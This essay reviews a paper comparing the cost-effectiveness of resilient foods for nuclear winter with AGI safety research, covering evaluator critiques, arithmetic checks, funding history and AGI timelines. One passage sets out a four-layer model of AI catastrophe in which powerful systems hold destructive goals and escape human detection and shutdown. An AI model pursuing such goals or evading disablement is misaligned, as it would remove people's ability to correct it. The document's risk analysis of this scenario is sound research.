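Linch Zhang, also of Rethink Priorities, later cited the gap between the two sets of numbers in an argument about motivated reasoning among effective altruists. If people tend to reach the conclusions they want, closer scrutiny should usually lower their estimates, as it did here. Sempere responded that ALLFED was uniquely transparent rather than uniquely bad, and that he still estimated its impact to be large. One downward revision is weak evidence of bias, and only organisations that publish their models can have them revised.

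Buhl estimated that a series of increasingly large pilots, costing $10 million to $100 million in total, would cost about $260 million for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. That is a reduction of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, near the middle of the range that Denkenberger and colleagues give for AGI safety. Buhl spent less than 20 hours on the estimate, had no background in the subject and warned that it probably contained mistakes.

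Buhl estimates that ALLFED is about 100 times more optimistic than Buhl is. Most of the difference comes from the loss per war, which Buhl put at 0.12% to 2%. Buhl also left out the 10% shortfall, expecting its contribution to be trivial. The two are closer on what preparation can achieve, where ALLFED is only two to five times more optimistic. Buhl gave the pilots a 15% to 60% chance of producing strong national plans, which would remove 5% to 30% of the risk from nuclear winter.

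*Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks* estimates that fully preventing the food shocks from nuclear winter and similar events, everywhere and until 2100, would increase humanity's potential by about 0.4%. In the worked example above, a few years of pilots and planning achieve nearly four times as much. The 0.4% is also very uncertain and could even be negative, because saving some countries from famine might shift global influence towards badly governed ones. Yet a $10 million project would need to deliver only about a thousandth of the full benefit to match the author's benchmark for spending on the long-term future, so preparation can be a good use of money even if the 2022 paper's estimate is far too high.

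### Pilots and funding since 2021

The case for feasibility still rests mainly on engineering calculations. Denkenberger estimated in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*) that sugar from converted paper mills could supply all of a person's calories for about a dollar a day. Seaweed could in theory supply 160% of the world's calories in less than a year. That would first require 300 times the world's current capacity for twisting rope, which holds the plants near the surface, but the machines are simple and cost about $10,000 each. Buhl points out that people can eat only a limited amount of seaweed, and that greenhouses could provide at best a third of the world's food after a year.

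ALLFED's early modelling also assumed countries would cooperate. Denkenberger described a failure to cooperate as a major risk, citing 2007 and 2008, when food production fell short by less than 1% but export bans tripled or quadrupled the price of rice. He hoped that showing countries how everyone could eat would persuade them to keep trading.

Testing these claims on a large scale would take money that ALLFED never got. In *2021 ALLFED highlights*, it asked for about $100 million over five years, for demonstrations such as converting a paper factory. In the *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal*, it asked for only $160,000 to $250,000 for technology pilots, less than the cheapest pilot plant in the paper's comparison. Denkenberger asked for $800,000 in the 2025 *ALLFED emergency appeal* to avoid halving the budget. ALLFED did halve its programmes and team that year, according to *Support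 ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food*, because most funders of work on global catastrophes had moved to AI. It needed about $400,000 to keep its core team and main projects going for another year.

Recent work has therefore been cheap. ALLFED has worked with governments in Australia, Southeast Asia and Brazil, and has turned to small experiments such as growth-chamber trials. Pennsylvania State University also runs such trials and has received about $3 million from the funder Open Philanthropy for research on emergency food. These projects can show which crops would survive and whether officials are interested, but not how quickly anyone could convert a factory.

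Some analysts would not put pilots first. *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter* favoured spending about $1 million on persuading governments to prepare. A reply objected that the report undervalued research by equating it with pilots and field tests, and warned that acting without enough research could backfire.

### How long the preparation would stay useful

Preparation loses its value as technology and institutions change. It lasts an average of 75 years in Sandberg's Expert model and 20 years in the Survey model. The 75-year figure is roughly the time industry takes to replace its infrastructure. Denkenberger and colleagues also write that AGI would end the benefit early, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a failure of agriculture. Sandberg's estimate therefore only makes sense if AGI is a long way off.

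The benefit is roughly proportional to the number of years, so halving the period would cut the benefit by about half. The table keeps all other inputs the same, including those for AGI safety.

| Years of use | Survey model: potential saved from nuclear war | Survey model: 100 millionth dollar compared with AGI safety | Expert model: potential saved from nuclear war | Expert model: 100 millionth dollar compared with AGI safety |
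|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (20 and 75) | 1.5% | 6 times | 0.5% | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3 times | 0.07% | 0.5 times |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.5 times | 0.035% | 0.3 times |

The figures for the shorter periods should be slightly better, perhaps by a third, because both models assume a higher yearly chance of war in the near future than later. Even so, resilient foods lose their lead at the 100 millionth dollar in the Expert model. With five years of use, the next dollar spent on them would still be ahead, by about 100 times in the Survey model and 7 times in the Expert model.

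Forecasts of AGI made in late 2026 differ by more than a decade. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave that probability as a provisional estimate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If Legg is right, AGI would probably arrive before a five-year programme begun now had finished. If full automation arrives in 2040, the completed work would be useful for about eight years before then.

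Preparation would still have some value after AGI arrived, because somebody would have to build the factories and a nuclear war could happen before they did. Denkenberger has argued that the yearly risk of nuclear war has risen since 2021, partly because AI may be destabilising, but accepts that shorter timelines may leave fewer years in which the risk matters. The risk would have to rise a great deal to make up for the lost years. For 5 years of use to produce the same benefit as 20 in the Survey model, the yearly chance of war would have to be about 2.4%, and for 5 years to match 75 in the Expert model, it would have to be about 7.5%. Short timelines therefore favour work that produces results within months, such as making sure governments know these foods exist, over pilot plants that take years to build.

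## What AGI safety money achieves, and whether the two can be compared

To estimate the gain per dollar from AGI safety research, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which worked from January to May 2017 to decide where to give £10,000. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Sittler and Jacob L judged that the project had less impact than they had hoped but that its quantitative models were useful.

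Denkenberger and his colleagues concede that nobody had formally published the AGI model, but they call it the only credible one publicly available. Denkenberger had earlier named a model by Michael Dickens as another possible comparison and left it for future work.

Denkenberger and colleagues changed the Oxford model in ways that mostly favored AGI safety in the comparison. In their 2021 paper on power failures, they explain that they raised the cost of a researcher, dropped one method of calculation, and estimated the value of adding one more researcher instead of the value of the average researcher. The changes doubled the estimated value of money spent on AGI safety and made that estimate much more uncertain.

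### From one researcher to a share of the future

The calculation starts with the share of humanity's long-term potential that AGI is expected to destroy, after accounting for all the safety work that others will do anyway. One method takes a 16% total existential risk over the next century and attributes 26% of it to AGI, which gives about 4%. The other estimates the loss from AGI directly, at 8%. Denkenberger and his colleagues give the 4% twice the weight of the 8%, because estimating in two steps requires more thought. The weighted average is about 5.4%.

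They then assume that 500 people will be working on safety by the time risky systems exist, and that doubling all their work would avert a further 3% of the bad outcomes. Each of the 500 extra researchers would therefore avert 0.006% on average. The first of them would do about 1.4 times as much as the average, because returns diminish. Hiring one researcher today also draws others into the field, for an eventual gain of 2.3 researchers, and a whole career costs $6 million. Multiplying the averages gives:

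0.054 × (0.03 ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ 6,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per dollar

A million dollars spent on AGI safety would thus protect about 0.00017% of humanity's potential, compared with 0.013% for resilient foods on Sandberg's inputs. The paper doesn't state the AGI safety figure, but it equals 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, which is within the published range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1 × 10⁻¹¹.

The 3% figure is the weakest input. Its range of 0.1% to 10% is the widest in this half of the model, and the paper offers no evidence for it. The 2.3 figure favors AGI safety, as the paper acknowledges, because someone would also have to pay the additional recruits.

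### How the inputs have aged

The estimate of AGI risk was low even for 2022. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that their 16% total agrees with Toby Ord's, but Ord attributed about 10 percentage points of that to AI, nearly twice their 5.4%.

*What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a way of building up such an estimate, proposed by Cappelen and colleagues. In their model, AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail:

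- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

If each of the four layers had an independent 50% chance of failing, the risk would be about 6%, close to the 2022 figure. AI has advanced so much since then that the scientific barrier now looks far less dependable. Without that layer, and with the others still at 50%, the risk would be 12.5%. If each of the four had an 80% chance of failing, it would be 41%.

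Doubling the risk doubles the estimated value of AGI safety money if the share of bad outcomes averted stays the same. But someone who thinks the risk is high because alignment is very hard should also expect extra researchers to avert a smaller share of it.

A larger field, by contrast, lowers the value of the next dollar, since the model divides by the number of researchers. The paper expects the field to receive $3 billion, which is also the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. Denkenberger chose the $3 billion figure in 2017, partly because OpenAI already had about $1 billion. In a 2026 forum comment, he wrote that spending will clearly go well beyond that figure, especially if one counts the pay and stock options of safety staff at AI companies. If spending reached $30 billion at the same cost per researcher, the next dollar would be worth a tenth as much.

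If AGI arrives in five years, funding a researcher's career costs less because a donor has to pay for only those years. But the researcher also gets less done and has less time to attract others.

The table shows how much each input would have to change, by itself, for AGI safety to be as cost-effective as what the paper calls the 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods. It uses the published results, in which that dollar is 6 times as cost-effective as AGI safety in the Survey model and 4 times in the Expert model.

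| AGI safety input | Published average | Needed to match the Survey model | Needed to match the Expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the future lost to AGI | 5.4% | 32% | 22% |
| Bad outcomes averted by doubling the work | 3% | 18% | 12% |
| Eventual number of researchers | 500 | about 80 | 125 |
| Researchers gained per recruit | 2.3 | 14 | 9 |
| Cost of a career | $6 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

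Smaller changes can combine. An 11% loss from AGI, with 6% of bad outcomes averted, would be enough to match the Expert model.

### Logarithmic returns

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the money spent adds the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. If a field has received $1 million and its budget will take it to $100 million, the value of the next dollar relative to the average is:

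99 ÷ ln(100) ≈ 21

The last dollar is worth a hundredth of the next one and about a fifth of the average. These proportions roughly fit the published Survey results of 400, 20 and 6 times. The paper's text gives "5 times" for the next dollar, which looks like the inverse of that fifth.

Sandberg's results fit a different budget, the $40 million that his preparations cost. At that budget, the rule makes the next dollar worth about 11 times the average and the last dollar about a quarter of the average. The published Expert multiples are 100 for the next dollar, 10 on average and 4 for the dollar labelled the 100 millionth, which therefore appears to be the 40 millionth. On the same curve, the Expert multiple for the actual 100 millionth dollar would be about 1, which would make resilient foods and AGI safety about equally cost-effective.

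Pennsylvania State University's $3 million alone has at least quadrupled the total spent on resilient foods since 2022. Under the logarithmic rule, the next dollar for resilient foods is therefore also worth less than it was then, at most about a quarter as much.

The paper estimates the value of an extra dollar for AGI safety on top of all the money that field is expected to receive, but it estimates the value of an extra dollar for resilient foods on top of only the money already spent. This is fair if resilient foods will receive little other funding. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that plans for converting factories might never get written without new funding, whereas the billions already committed to AGI safety would pay for any comparable opportunity there. ALLFED's later trouble raising money supports the first claim, but the second assumes that AGI safety funders find every good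 project.

In the Unjournal review, Bates questioned whether the logarithmic curve suits resilient foods. Bates argued that if the money pays to develop a food, there is no benefit until the 86 millionth dollar completes the work. Bates was surprised that Denkenberger and colleagues had not tested other curves, since so much depends on this one. They replied that the budget covers separate pieces of research, planning and piloting. They said that some early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, and that a year of such work had already helped them identify which foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost.

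The reply is convincing about the cheapest step, telling governments about resilient foods that already exist, because that requires no invention. It doesn't show that the value of each extra dollar falls exactly as fast as a logarithm implies. If every dollar spent on resilient foods did equal good, the next one would be worth 20 or 10 times as much as a dollar spent on AGI safety, instead of 400 or 100 times. These lower figures are the averages, and they are safer to use because they don't depend on the shape of the curve.

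### Whether the published multiples add up

However, the averages don't follow from the published inputs. Multiplying out the Survey model's inputs for nuclear war and the 10% shortfall together gives about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, and Sandberg's inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. These are roughly 270 and 75 times the 1.7 × 10⁻¹² for AGI safety, but the paper reports multiples of 20 and 10.

Multiplying averages is crude, but it's unlikely to explain such a large gap. For the published multiples to be right, the average gain from AGI safety would have to be about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar. Both are higher than the paper's 95th percentile for that gain, 1 × 10⁻¹¹, so a few draws would have to be enormous.

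The number of researchers could produce such draws. The program draws it from a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with 5% of values below 90 and 5% above 1,000. The curve extends below zero, so about 2% of draws would be negative unless the program excludes them, and a few would be tiny positive numbers. Because the model divides by the number of researchers, a draw of one researcher makes AGI safety money 500 times as valuable as a draw of 500. If just one of 32,000 draws were a thousandth of a researcher, the average would rise more than tenfold.

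This is a conjecture, and there is reason to doubt it. Draws so close to zero should be rare, and small but sensible counts wouldn't even double the average. Both versions of the model are public in Guesstimate, a web tool for this kind of calculation, so anyone could find out whether the conjecture is right by inspecting the individual draws.

If a few extreme random draws are responsible, correcting them would raise the multiples and strengthen the paper's conclusion. The confidence figures would hardly change, because each draw that favors AGI safety counts only once in them, however large its result.

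### What it takes to reverse the result

In their robustness test, Denkenberger and colleagues cut the Survey model's yearly chance of nuclear war to 0.0048%, the loss from a 10% shortfall to 0.005%, and the share of war damage averted to 3%. Together, these changes reversed the model's result for the next dollar, with resilient foods doing about a fifth as much good per dollar as AGI safety.

For AGI safety to do more good than resilient foods, the Expert model needed pessimistic values for the same three inputs, plus a cost of $100 million and only 30 years of use. Resilient foods then did a little under half as much good.

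Resilient foods' lead for the average dollar takes fewer changes to reverse. By rough arithmetic with the same pessimistic values, a lower chance of war alone would put AGI safety ahead in the Expert model, while the Survey model would also need the lower loss from a food shortfall.

Denkenberger and his coauthors varied none of the AGI inputs, on the grounds that the Oxford group had already considered the uncertainties in its model. This leaves half the comparison out of the sensitivity analysis. Raising the share of bad outcomes averted from 3% to 10%, the optimistic end of its range, would more than triple the value of AGI safety money.

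Bates found the test clever but thought it hid a great deal of uncertainty, because it uses only values within the authors' own ranges. The yearly chance of war could be below 0.0048%, for example. Bates concluded that the result would fail if the authors had misjudged the pessimistic end of any one of the five inputs. That conclusion is too strong for the next dollar in the Survey model, where resilient foods would still be more than 200 times as cost-effective as AGI safety if nuclear war were impossible, because they would also help in a 10% food shortfall. But Bates is right that a robustness test can be no more reliable than its ranges, several of which come from eight survey answers.

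### Why not compare with doing nothing?

Bates's broader objection was to using AGI safety as the yardstick. A cost-effectiveness analysis normally compares a project with the status quo. If resilient foods are instead compared with AGI safety, a mediocre case for them can look excellent if the case for AGI safety is poor. Bates argued that a direct comparison would make sense if the two causes shared a fixed budget, so that money for one had to come from the other. Otherwise, the AGI safety model only adds uncertainty. Bates also wanted evidence that this model matches the estimates that persuade people to fund AGI safety.

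Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the paper does report an absolute gain per dollar, though they agreed that they could have presented it more clearly. They added a comparison with the last dollar that Open Philanthropy expected to spend, which had not been available when they published. The estimated value of that dollar was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of a world saved, or one world per $200 trillion. This is a quarter of the pessimistic end of the paper's range for AGI safety, so AGI safety was hardly the weak comparison that Bates feared.

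The same reply contains an arithmetic error. It gives the median for resilient foods as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar and converts this to 500 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per billion dollars, or about 10,000 times Open Philanthropy's last dollar. The correct figures are 2,000 basis points and 40,000 times. The mistake may instead be in the first number, because 500 basis points would mean 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, which is close to the middle of the Survey model's range. Neither basis-point figure predicts the effect of spending a billion dollars, since the estimate is for a project costing about $100 million.

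The paper also compares the two causes by the cost of saving a life today. If an AGI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people, AGI safety saves an expected life for $16 to $12,000. The estimate for resilient foods is $0.20 to $400, counting only 10% food shortfalls. The charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for global health programmes run from $900 to $7,000. These comparisons need no assumptions about the far future, and they suggest that both causes could compete for ordinary humanitarian aid, which the paper puts at about $30 billion a year. The food figures still depend on the 2016 paper's estimates and on whether companies would develop the foods without charity, a question Bates raised that remains unanswered.

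### Two catastrophes in one world

Comparing the causes directly also led Denkenberger and colleagues to treat nuclear war and AGI as independent risks. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A nuclear war could prevent anyone from ever building AGI. In their reply to the evaluators, they list other links: militaries might use AI in nuclear command systems, a war might destroy chip factories, and survivors might feel more pressure to rely on autonomous systems. They considered a rigorous treatment of these links too large for the paper.

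Some of the interaction between the two risks is easy to estimate. Saving civilization from famine is worth less if AGI later destroys it. A 5.4% loss from AGI lowers the value of resilient foods by about 5%, which is trivial beside the other uncertainties. Higher estimates of AGI risk shift the comparison toward AGI safety in two ways. A 50% loss, for example, would halve the value of resilient foods and make a dollar for AGI safety worth about nine times as much as in the paper.

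Other links are harder to assign to one cause. The introduction to the survey listed "worse values being placed into" AGI among the ways a catastrophe could reduce humanity's potential. Some of the harm that respondents attributed to nuclear war may therefore be harm that AGI would do. Either food preparation or AGI safety work might prevent that harm, and the model cannot divide the credit between them.

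The two halves also start from different units. Survey respondents judged the effect of about $100 million, while the AGI half starts from the effect of a researcher. Denkenberger and colleagues note that biases in the two estimates are therefore unlikely to cancel out.

### How the evaluators rated the paper

The evaluators disagreed widely about the paper's quality. On a scale of 0 to 100, Bates gave it 40 overall, Anca Hanea 80 and Scott Janzwood 65. According to *The Unjournal*, the organisers chose people with complementary backgrounds, and the scores partly reflect that. Bates focused on the economic logic and the survey. Hanea, who works on risk and expert judgement but had no experience with catastrophic risks, found most of the modelling choices reasonable, though the paper was too dense to follow easily. Janzwood, a political scientist, declined to rate the methods and disclosed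 that he was friends with Sandberg, who had sat on his doctoral committee.

Only two of the three evaluators rated the paper's methods. Bates gave them 50 and Hanea gave them 70. All three scored the paper's relevance to global priorities at 80 or more, and Bates gave the highest score, 90. But Bates considered it premature to move money from AGI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

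### Denkenberger's view in 2026

In the 2026 forum comment, Denkenberger conceded that the published figures for the next dollar were out of date because resilient foods had since received more money. But he thought the value of a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars hadn't changed much relative to AGI safety since 2021. He was taking into account the higher risk of war, the shorter timelines, and the extra money for AGI safety, which lowers the value of another dollar there. He also thought the yearly risk of engineered pandemics had risen.

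He also pointed to another forum user's estimate that AGI safety costs $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. The median in his own papers was $2.5 million. The two figures differ by about a factor of two, which is unusually close for estimates this uncertain. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and it applies only to AGI safety, not to resilient foods.

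The comment doesn't estimate the size of the changes, so it doesn't show whether they cancel out. If short timelines cut the useful life of food preparation to five years, eventual spending on AGI safety would have to reach about $12 billion to keep the Survey model's multiples the same, and about $45 billion to keep the Expert model's the same. Doubling the estimated risk from AGI would double both amounts.
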